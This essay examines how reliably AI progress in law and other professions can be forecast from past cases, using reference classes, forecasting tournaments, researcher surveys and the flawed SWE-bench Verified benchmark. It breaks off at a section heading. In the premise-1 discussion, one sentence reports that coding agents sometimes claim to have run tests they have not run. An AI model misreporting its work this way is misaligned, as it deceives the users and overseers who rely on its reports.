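# Forecasting AI progress in professional fields from past cases

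## Forecasting from past cases, and the argument from software

Forecasting from past cases means predicting how something will turn out from how similar things turned out before. Engineers forecast the cost of roads this way, and publishers forecast book sales. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often use the case of software engineering, the profession where AI ability has risen fastest and where researchers have measured it most closely. They hope the record of AI in programming will show roughly what to expect in law, finance, medicine and other office professions, and when.

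*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) popularized this idea. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, wrote that he now describes an application in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished work. He argued that people in law, finance, medicine and accounting are about to go through what programmers went through in the past year, within one to five years and perhaps sooner. Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, replied a day later in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026). He accepted that automation of programming had begun but denied that other professions would follow so quickly. Looking at how forecasters use precedents for subjects less novel than AI can help us judge between the two views.

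### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out much of the theory in the 1970s. *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) distinguishes two kinds of information. When a publisher forecasts the sales of a new novel, singular information is what she knows about that novel, such as its author, style and plot, and distributional information is what she knows about how novels sell in general. People rely on singular information even when it is sparse and unreliable. Forecasters now call reasoning from the details of the case the *inside view*, and reasoning from how similar cases turned out the *outside view*.

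The inside view tends to be too optimistic about plans, partly because many small risks combine into a large one. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. If ten such mishaps each have an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40%, which is higher than most people would guess. Kahneman and Tversky called the tendency to underestimate how long projects take the *planning fallacy*.

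*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own life. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and each member wrote down how many months the project would need, with guesses ranging from 18 to 30. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own guess but had not used it. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

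### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, turned the outside view into a procedure that the British government adopted for transport schemes in 2004. A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that their outcomes can be used to forecast it. The forecaster chooses a class broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a real comparison. She then sets out the outcomes as a distribution and places the new case in it.

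Of the 172 completed road projects in Flyvbjerg's class, half overran their estimates by more than about 15%, and a fifth by more than 32%. Planners who estimate that a new motorway will cost £100 million should therefore budget £115 million if they accept an even chance of an overrun, or £132 million if they accept only a 20% chance. This calculation ignores the soil, the route and the contractor. Planners may add less only if they have evidence that they estimate better than the planners of the earlier projects did.

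How much should such evidence move a forecast? Kahneman and Tversky proposed a formula:

forecast = class average + r × (estimate from the details − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past predictions of this sort and what actually happened. The forecast is the class average when r = 0, because the details are worthless, and the forecaster can trust the details completely when r = 1. Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. He believes he would pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives an r of roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. His forecast should therefore be 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. For a detailed theory of why law will or won't yield to AI, r can be high only if such theories have a record of coming true, and that record is short.

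Forecasts based on past cases will hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome, and AI may be one. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this objection, but answered that a fallible forecaster can catch the few real exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others. They also accepted that some questions have almost no useful precedents, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. Flyvbjerg concedes something similar about new and unfamiliar technologies.

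Forecasters can sometimes compare unlike cases by measuring a different quantity. The costs of two very different inventions are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they went over budget may be comparable. Similarly, nobody has a distribution of the dates on which AI took over professions, but forecasters can collect data from many tests on how long AI systems took to go from a first passable score to expert level.

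### The reference class problem

The *reference class problem* is that any case belongs to many classes, and outcomes differ from class to class. The logician John Venn raised it in 1876 with the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, whose chance of reaching sixty-one depends on whether we count him among Englishmen, men of fifty or consumptives. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises in versions of every major interpretation of probability, including the subjectivist one, so a forecaster cannot avoid it by calling her probability a personal degree of belief.

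The problem arises even in Flyvbjerg's orderly field of construction. His tables class guided buses on wheels with roads and guided buses on tracks with railways. To keep the risk of an overrun to 20%, a £100 million scheme on wheels needs a budget of £132 million, and one on tracks needs £157 million. If a design falls somewhere between the two, the planner's choice of category changes the budget by £25 million.

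AI in law could plausibly belong to at least three reference classes. Shumer groups it with AI in software, which gives a forecast of large change within about five years. Kahn says Shumer believes that gains in programming reach other fields about a year later.

The expected wait is longer if the comparison is with self-driving cars. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at the carmaker Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described their history to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. A truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014 Karpathy took a ride in a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, and it drove so well that he thought a product was close. Ten years later Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* puts the figure for March 2026 at half a million, in some ten American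 cities. On that precedent, a legal AI system that impresses a law firm's partners in 2026 might work for clients unsupervised in the mid-2030s, in a few places at first, and then spread fast.

Karpathy's explanation is that where failure would do great harm, a demonstration is easy to build but a product is hard. He puts serious software in the same class as self-driving cars, because one mistake in production code can leak the personal records of millions of people. This makes it harder to contrast software with self-driving. By his reasoning, the precedent of fast progress applies to casual programming, and the rest of software engineering may still face a decade of slow progress. He is a cautious forecaster in general, and Fortune (2025) reported his view that AI with human-level general ability is at least a decade off.

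The remaining class is earlier office technology, such as the computer. Karpathy told Patel that he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in economic growth figures and could not find them, because each technology spread so gradually that its effects blended into existing growth. If AI follows this pattern, law would absorb it over decades, losing some tasks along the way, with no single year standing out. This is the weakest of the three precedents as evidence about a single profession, because computers could have transformed the work of legal secretaries without visibly changing national output.

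### What a forecast is about

These forecasts disagree partly because they measure different things. The software precedent is about what AI systems can do, the self-driving precedent is about when a company can sell the technology without a human in charge, and the computer precedent is about when the economy changes. A forecaster has to choose one of these and set criteria in advance for *resolution*, which means settling the forecast against what happened. Shumer gives other professions one to five years from 2026, and Kahn stands by his earlier prediction that AI would massively transform knowledge work by 2029. Their dates overlap, but they disagree about full automation, which neither defines precisely enough for the disagreement to be resolved.

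A *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems, provides ready-made criteria for a forecast. For example, GDPval, from the AI company OpenAI, covers professional tasks in fields from law to manufacturing and health care, and experts compare the output of AI systems with human work. A forecast of a benchmark score is easy to resolve, but using it to predict progress in a profession requires a separate argument.

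The systems that now matter most for professional work are *agents*. An agent is an AI model that uses tools step by step, responding to the results, until it finishes or stops. Shumer describes one that writes the code for an application, opens the application, clicks through the buttons and changes what does not work. To do this, the model needs a *scaffold*, the software around it that supplies the loop, the tools, the prompts, the memory and the checks. A better score can come from a better model or a better scaffold, and a scaffold built for programmers may be of little use to a lawyer.

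A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates time horizons from tasks of many lengths, mostly in software. A horizon of two hours at 50% means that the system fails on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the system itself runs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained to Kahn that Shumer had left out the success rates, and that most businesses do not want a system that fails one time in five, let alone one in two. His complaint is fair when time horizons are used to show that a system is ready for work, but it matters less when they are used to measure the speed of progress, which is forecasters' main use for them.

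Forecasts of dates are usually given as medians. A panel's *median forecast* is the middle answer, with half the panel giving earlier dates and half later ones. One person's median forecast is the date by which she thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. A median doesn't show how much opinions vary, and everyone on a panel can be wrong in the same direction. Every member of Kahneman's curriculum team, for example, guessed 30 months or less, which was too low.

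A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Most people are poorly calibrated. When they give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value should fall outside it about 2% of the time. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were the exception, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to constant repetition with quick feedback. People who forecast AI get neither, so their ranges are probably too narrow.

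### The argument in four premises

The argument from software, set out in full, runs as follows.

1. The measured gains in software are gains in the ability to do the work.
2. Forecasters can identify the causes of those gains.
3. Another field, such as law, shares those causes.
4. The causes will go on operating.

Therefore that field will follow a similar path: AI ability in it will rise at a comparable rate, perhaps from a later start.

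The argument from software has to rely on causes because software is only one case. Flyvbjerg had 172 roads and could calculate how often each outcome occurred. One profession gives no distribution, so forecasters can't tell whether its history was typical or a fluke. They have to explain why AI improved so fast at programming and check whether the explanation applies to other professions. The explanation could be wrong, or it could be right about programming but not apply elsewhere.

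Premise 1 is false if test scores have risen but usable work has not. That could happen if the test problems were in the systems' training data, or if poor code can pass the tests. Kahn reports that many developers find that AI-written code passes basic tests but is inefficient and insecure, and that coding agents sometimes claim to have run tests they haven't run. Shumer supports the premise with his own experience of building new applications. Kahn observes that the most enthusiastic users work alone or at young companies, without old systems to maintain or compliance rules to satisfy. So the premise could well hold for a new phone app but not for a bank's payment system.

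Two rival explanations bear on premise 2. City AM's *Most people have no idea how good AI is* quotes Shumer's explanation that AI companies "focused on making AI great at writing code first" because building AI takes a lot of code. Kahn's explanation is *verifiability*, meaning how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can check work. Bad code may fail to compile or fail its tests, and a company can run such checks automatically, millions of times, to train a model by trial and error. If the companies' attention caused the progress in software, law will improve once they turn to it, but if verifiability was the cause, law will improve only once it has something like a test suite. Premise 2 fails if nobody can separate the two explanations, which is a real risk because companies had good reason to invest where checking was cheap. A field with plenty of investment but poor verifiability would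 be more informative than further study of software.

Premise 3 fails for law if verifiability drove most of the progress in software and law has too little of it. Kahn's evidence is GDPval, where human experts agreed with one another about AI outputs only 71% of the time and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. He infers that an automated check on professional work might be wrong a third of the time. This overstates the problem, because the grader came within five points of the experts' own rate of agreement, and some of the disagreement must be honest difference of opinion. Training is still difficult, though, because a model cannot learn a standard more exactly than the people who set it agree on it. AI companies are trying to buy a substitute for automated checks, and according to Kahn they pay millions to firms such as Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and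 accountants to give feedback on AI outputs. Some legal work is also easier to verify than the rest. Software can quickly check whether a cited judgment exists, but it may never become clear whether advising a client to settle was wise.

Premise 4 is false if money, computing power or suitable training tasks run short, or if the last stretch to dependable work needs something that the earlier gains did not. Shumer writes that "the trajectory only goes one direction", which is an extrapolation, as was the forecast by Kahneman's colleagues. He has a better argument in the passage that City AM quotes, which is that AI that writes code helps to build the next AI, so progress in software would speed up progress everywhere. Karpathy is unconvinced. He told Patel that engineers have always used their latest tools, from compilers to search engines, to build the next ones, and that growth stayed smooth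 throughout. He also describes the road to a dependable product as a "march of nines", in which each step, from 90% reliability to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. If he is right, the causes of progress could continue at full strength in law for years after the first impressive demonstration, and a client would still need a lawyer to read every page.

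## How forecasts of AI in mathematics, general knowledge and everyday tasks fared

Trust in any detailed theory about AI in law has to be based on how earlier forecasts of AI turned out. Most of the forecasts with known outcomes are about mathematics and exam questions, and a few are about games, school essays and image recognition.

### The MATH and MMLU contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people competed for prizes of $5,000 per benchmark. They predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level. The other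 two tested image and video recognition.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt, who had expected slower progress, called the 2025 forecast a big update for him. The score in June 2022 was already 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the best system scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. They did better on video recognition, where they expected 73.0% and the result was 75.3%. They were too optimistic about the benchmark of images altered to fool the system, where they expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

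The jump on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google released the result on the day of the deadline. If it had done so a day later, most of the forecasters' error for 2022 would have disappeared, but they would still have been wrong about how close the advance was.

Some of the error may have come from the contest itself. The average payout was about $20 per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on its shape. The score reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, meaning the group had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026.

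Steinhardt then made his own forecasts, which he registered in July 2022. His *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes how his research group spent one meeting brainstorming what might raise the scores. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares the forecasts with the results. The MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at his 41st percentile, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did.

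Hypermind's forecasters again did badly on MMLU, even though they had an extra month of information. Their median forecast was 72.5% when Steinhardt published his own, and he pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74.2%.

Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could check it as well as the forecast itself. He had listed possible improvements to MATH scores, such as larger models and better prompts, and guessed how many percentage points each might add. Afterward, he roughly estimated that a larger and better-trained model had added about 11 points and training it on step-by-step solutions about 8, while having less mathematical training data had subtracted 1. He had listed most of these factors and guessed their sizes about right, though he had forgotten that future models would also train on more data. This is some evidence that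 an inside view of AI can work a year ahead, but it comes from two questions and one forecaster.

The outcome also depended on whether the rules allowed tools. Weeks after the 2023 deadline, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code, about 15 points above the winning score. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether such a system should count, since students take these competitions without calculators. A forecaster who predicted every technical advance could still have been off by about 15 points after misreading the rule on tools.

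Accounts of the contest differ on whether AI researchers or professional forecasters were further off, and both versions come from Steinhardt. In 2022 he thought the typical researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. No researcher had registered a forecast, so he relied on his own surprise, his impression that his colleagues expected less progress than he did, and anecdotes, such as someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. In 2023, when there were recorded forecasts to compare, he reversed his view. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts in a separate tournament, then that tournament's professional forecasters, and Hypermind last.

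The later ranking deserves more trust because people had written those forecasts down in advance. Steinhardt suspects that the 2022 researchers looked worse partly because he was relying on memories of hallway conversations, and that people think harder when they have to commit to numbers for a reward. Experts who volunteer for tournaments may also be better forecasters than their colleagues.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

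The experts in Steinhardt's ranking came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists, including AI researchers, or *superforecasters* (generalists with an excellent record on earlier questions). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives for accuracy and for arguments that improved others' forecasts.

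The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension.

| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
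| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four rows, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The same general improvement in language models drove all of them, so anyone who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong on all four.

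Timing may also have helped the experts, since Steinhardt notes that they may have heard about Minerva before the deadline. In their first forecasts, made around July 2022, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, which Minerva had already nearly reached. Both groups could revise their forecasts until October. Even so, in August 2023 Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' revised 95th percentile for 2024, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The chances were 15% and 30% for the experts. If the groups had judged their ranges well, all four figures would have been near 5%.

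The systems that won gold medals at the olympiad in 2025 all failed on the sixth problem, usually the hardest. By July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several systems had perfect scores.

Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much from green technology, the experts more so. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less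 accurate about green technology. Their advantage on AI may therefore reflect a general faith in technology as much as knowledge of AI.

Over the 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate but still did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, and about quantities that change slowly, so the result may not support forecasting AI by extending trends. The AI questions were different. For example, a forecast of no change made in October 2022 would have kept the MATH score at about 50%, but it was almost 70% by the following June.

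Extrapolating the trend would also have been unreliable. In August 2021 the MATH benchmark was new and all scores on it were low, so there was no upward trend to extrapolate. By June 2022 the score had risen 43 points in about ten months. A straight line through those two results reaches 100% in mid-2023, about 30 points too high. The result for all 38 questions is therefore weak support for using trend lines to forecast AI progress, at least where the record is short.

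### What AI researchers expected, task by task

Benchmarks cover a narrow range of work. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, instead surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about long lists of separate tasks, from folding laundry to writing a pop song. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports on the 2022 survey (738 respondents) and the 2023 survey (2,778 respondents).

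Researchers in the 2023 survey forecast when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each researcher answered for four tasks, so every task got about 250 answers. Half the researchers gave the years by which they thought the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest gave the chance of success within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The authors fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

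Few of these forecasts have clear outcomes yet. Those from the 2016 survey of 352 experts have the best record so far. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked them in 2023 and found them remarkably good. The experts had thought that AI would probably be writing high-school history essays by 2023, and it was. Only one task fell outside their 90% intervals. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

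The table lists some of these tasks alongside others from the Hypermind contest. The olympiad date comes from readers of Steinhardt's 2022 results, who noted that Metaculus had just shortened its estimate from ten years to seven.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solve half of the MATH problems | About June 2025 (Hypermind, 2021) | June 2022 |
| Win gold at the mathematics olympiad | About 2029 (Metaculus, 2022) | July 2025 |
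| Score 73% on a video recognition benchmark | June 2022 (Hypermind, 2021) | Reached by June 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | Probably by 2023 (AI researchers, 2016) | Reached by 2023 |
| Score 70% on images altered to fool the system | June 2022 (Hypermind, 2021) | Not reached by June 2022 |
| Beat people at Angry Birds | 90% sure by 2023 (AI researchers, 2016) | Not reached by 2023 |

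The Angry Birds case is hard to explain if AI progress depends only on how easily a computer can check the work. A video game scores the player automatically, so a company can train a system on it by trial and error as cheaply as on programming. Perhaps the game was hard in some other way, or perhaps no leading laboratory tried seriously. If none did, the researchers could still have been right that it was feasible. That second explanation would fit Shumer's view that AI improved at programming because companies chose to work on it.

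Grace and colleagues report that later respondents gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that could be compared with 2016, although the 2016 forecasts had done well. The later respondents also expected surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople to be automated later than the 2016 respondents had, but AI researchers sooner. One possible reason for the later dates is that people think in round numbers of years from the present. If a researcher always feels that a task is about eight years off, the forecast date moves back a year every year.

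The researchers' answers also changed with the wording. Their median forecast was that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is hardly more than a collection of tasks. When asked about tasks, those who named a year for each probability put the even chance 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. A forecaster who asks lawyers when AI will be able to do their job may therefore get a much later date than one who asks about drafting, research and negotiation separately, even if the lawyers agree about the technology.

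The order of the researchers' dates is also doubtful. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. Competition problems are not research, but AI earned perfect olympiad scores within three years of the survey, which makes a 20-year gap hard to believe.

### Why the forecasts missed

The Hypermind forecasters seem to have started from the current score and adjusted too little. A commenter on Steinhardt's review who had taken part in both Hypermind and the tournament recalled that Hypermind displayed the current values, and guessed that this lowered uninformed people's forecasts. The current score on MATH was also a poor guide because researchers had tried few approaches. Nobody had yet reported a MATH score with either of two techniques that Minerva's makers later used: prompting a language model with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning,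 and generating many answers and taking the most common one.

The forecasters erred partly in their choice of reference class. They gave most weight to the short history of MATH itself, when they could have looked at how scores on new benchmarks generally change. A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 results suggested LAMBADA as a comparison. On that benchmark, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. This is only one case, and the reader suggested it in hindsight, but anyone who had looked up the histories of ten or twenty benchmarks in 2021 would probably have given a score of 50% more than a negligible chance.

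Many of the ranges were also too narrow, as Kahneman and Tversky would have predicted. An error in the median matters less when the range is wide. Steinhardt and the tournament's AI experts had almost the same median for MATH in 2024, at 80.7% and 80%. His 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%, and Metaculus later gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed his and a 15% chance that it would exceed theirs. He credits practice at calibration for his wider range. The 2016 survey may have done well on the tasks listed near Angry Birds because averaging the curves of hundreds of people who disagree produces a wide range.

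### Do people always underestimate AI?

The record does not support a general rule that forecasters always underestimate AI and that any published date should be moved earlier, although these results have encouraged that view. The Hypermind forecasters overestimated progress on altered images, and Steinhardt slightly overestimated progress on MATH in 2023. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the result was 40.7%. At least one person who published forecasts for that year found that their forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark. Forecasters may have learned from their earlier mistakes, and some may have overcorrected.

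The questions with known answers are also a selected sample. People build benchmarks where current systems do badly and a computer can mark the answers. A score that starts at 6.9% can end up at most 7 points below a no-change forecast but as many as 93 points above it. Developers may then work on a benchmark because it is well known. The model that set the 2023 record on MATH had been trained on MATH problems, although GPT-4 set that year's MMLU record without any such training. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often reach *saturation* within two years of release, meaning that scores are too close to the ceiling to separate better systems from worse. Most of what professionals do has never been turned into a benchmark, so it has no history of scores.

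Early events are also overrepresented. The tournament asked in which year AI would win olympiad gold. If no system had won by 2025, that question would still be open and would not have counted in the forecasters' favour. Excluding it raises the average probability that superforecasters gave to the AI outcomes from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average from 24.6% to 30%. Those figures are still low, so selection does not fully explain the underestimate. But other questions in the tournament, such as the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, can resolve early only if progress is fast. Scoring the forecasts before slow outcomes have had time to arrive therefore overstates how often forecasters underestimated progress.

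A fairer test would start from a list of questions written years in advance and track every question until it resolved. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, but only 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The AI Impacts lists have the advantage of including laundry, surgery and house wiring as well as mathematics, but most of their forecast dates are still in the future.

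If a forecaster is predicting AI's score on a new set of legal questions that a computer can mark, the history of MATH and MMLU is a good reference class, and she should allow for a very large rise within a year or two. If she is predicting when AI will handle a client's dispute from beginning to end, almost nothing in this record resembles her question. In that case she has good reason to widen her range, but much less reason to move her median earlier.

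## How forecasts about software engineering fared

Forecasters have tried more methods on software engineering than on mathematics. They have run surveys, fitted a statistical model, written a detailed scenario and relied on personal judgment. People still argue about a prediction one chief executive made in an interview. Lawyers and doctors can use the results to judge how seriously to take the same kinds of forecast about their own professions. Many of the forecasts concern a single benchmark.

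### SWE-bench and its Verified subset

Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023 to test whether AI systems could repair real programs. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python. More than a third come from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Each problem began as a report on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that someone later resolved by changing the program. The AI system gets the report and the program as it stood before that change, and must write its own fix.

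The evaluators then run tests that the system has not seen. Some failed before the original repair and should pass after a correct one. Others already passed and should still pass if the new code has broken nothing else. The system gets credit for the problem only if it passes every test.

Many of the original problems were unfair. Some tests rejected correct repairs, and some reports were too vague to show what the tests required. In 2024 OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon quoted scores on it when they released new models.

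In the first tests of SWE-bench in 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the full set. By late November 2024, the record on the Verified set was 55%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that this record rose to 62% in December and 70% by the following May. Progress then slowed. The record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

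OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. One problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, a name not given in the problem description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. The tests for another problem covered three faults, although its description included only one.

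Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, because the problems and their fixes are public. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce fixes or exact details of some problems from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

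If 59.4% of the 138 problems in the audit are unfair, that is about 82 of the 500, so a system that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that. Unfair tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so small differences near the top are weak evidence of differences in ability. The earlier rise from 55% to about 75% is better evidence for the first premise of the argument from software, that measured gains are gains in ability, although memorised answers may have contributed to that rise too.

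### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 on their forecasts for the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through social media or the AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. One might expect such a group to overestimate progress.

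The table gives the median forecasts for five benchmarks. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means the system did not improve on the starting code, and a score of 1 means it matched a strong solution by a human expert.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Record at the start | Median forecast | Record at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing Python programs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
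| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Software repair was the only one of the five on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents gave sensible reasons for expecting a high score. The new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed well suited to code. AI companies were also competing for the record, and scores on other benchmarks had climbed quickly once they reached the middle of the range. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, agreed with these arguments and found it puzzling that the score had stopped near 80%. It doubted that faulty problems were the cause, because other analyses had put the error rate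 at 5% to 10% and 87% of the problems had been solved at some point by at least one model.

OpenAI's audit, published soon afterwards, makes faulty problems a much better explanation. The 87% figure doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model that has memorized a fix can pass an unfair test. The forecasters may have been roughly right about the systems but wrong about how many problems were fair.

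Respondents were furthest off on Cybench, by 20 points. Epoch AI found that many of those who explained their forecasts had not extended the existing trend, or had assumed that companies would not disclose high hacking scores. The organisers had also told respondents that the record was 35%, and learned only later that an American government institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, and adding that to the correct record gives 72%, which halves the error.

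The forecast on FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of when people answered. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the record jumped from 2% to 24%. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 had already reached in 2024. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two-thirds of the ranked respondents answered after the announcement.

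The same announcement may have pushed forecasts on SWE-bench Verified too high. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but that was the best of five attempts at each problem. Binksmith and colleagues counted only first attempts, because a working programmer cannot check her repair against hidden tests. Anyone who took 72% as the record started 10 points above the relevant first-attempt score.

The survey's largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The starting figure was again out of date, at $4.7 billion when the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. People who expected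 fast technical progress were slightly too optimistic about coding scores but far too pessimistic about revenue. Revenue is only rough evidence of usefulness, since customers also pay for tools they are just trying out, but this result counts against the idea that benchmark scores always rise faster than demand.

Some of the other questions were hard to settle. The organisers asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues announced that they could no longer resolve the question. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. The median respondent had given that outcome a 30% chance.

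The organisers' 2026 survey, which closed on 25 January, covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. For software, they replaced the SWE-bench question with one about METR's time horizon. The prediction market Manifold has the same question, titled *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* It resolves to the doubling time that best fits the leading models as of 31 December 2026. A doubling time has no 100% ceiling, so the problem that spoiled the SWE-bench forecasts cannot recur in the same form. The rules let the organisers use a successor to METR's set of tasks if it is comparably difficult.

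### The expert panel

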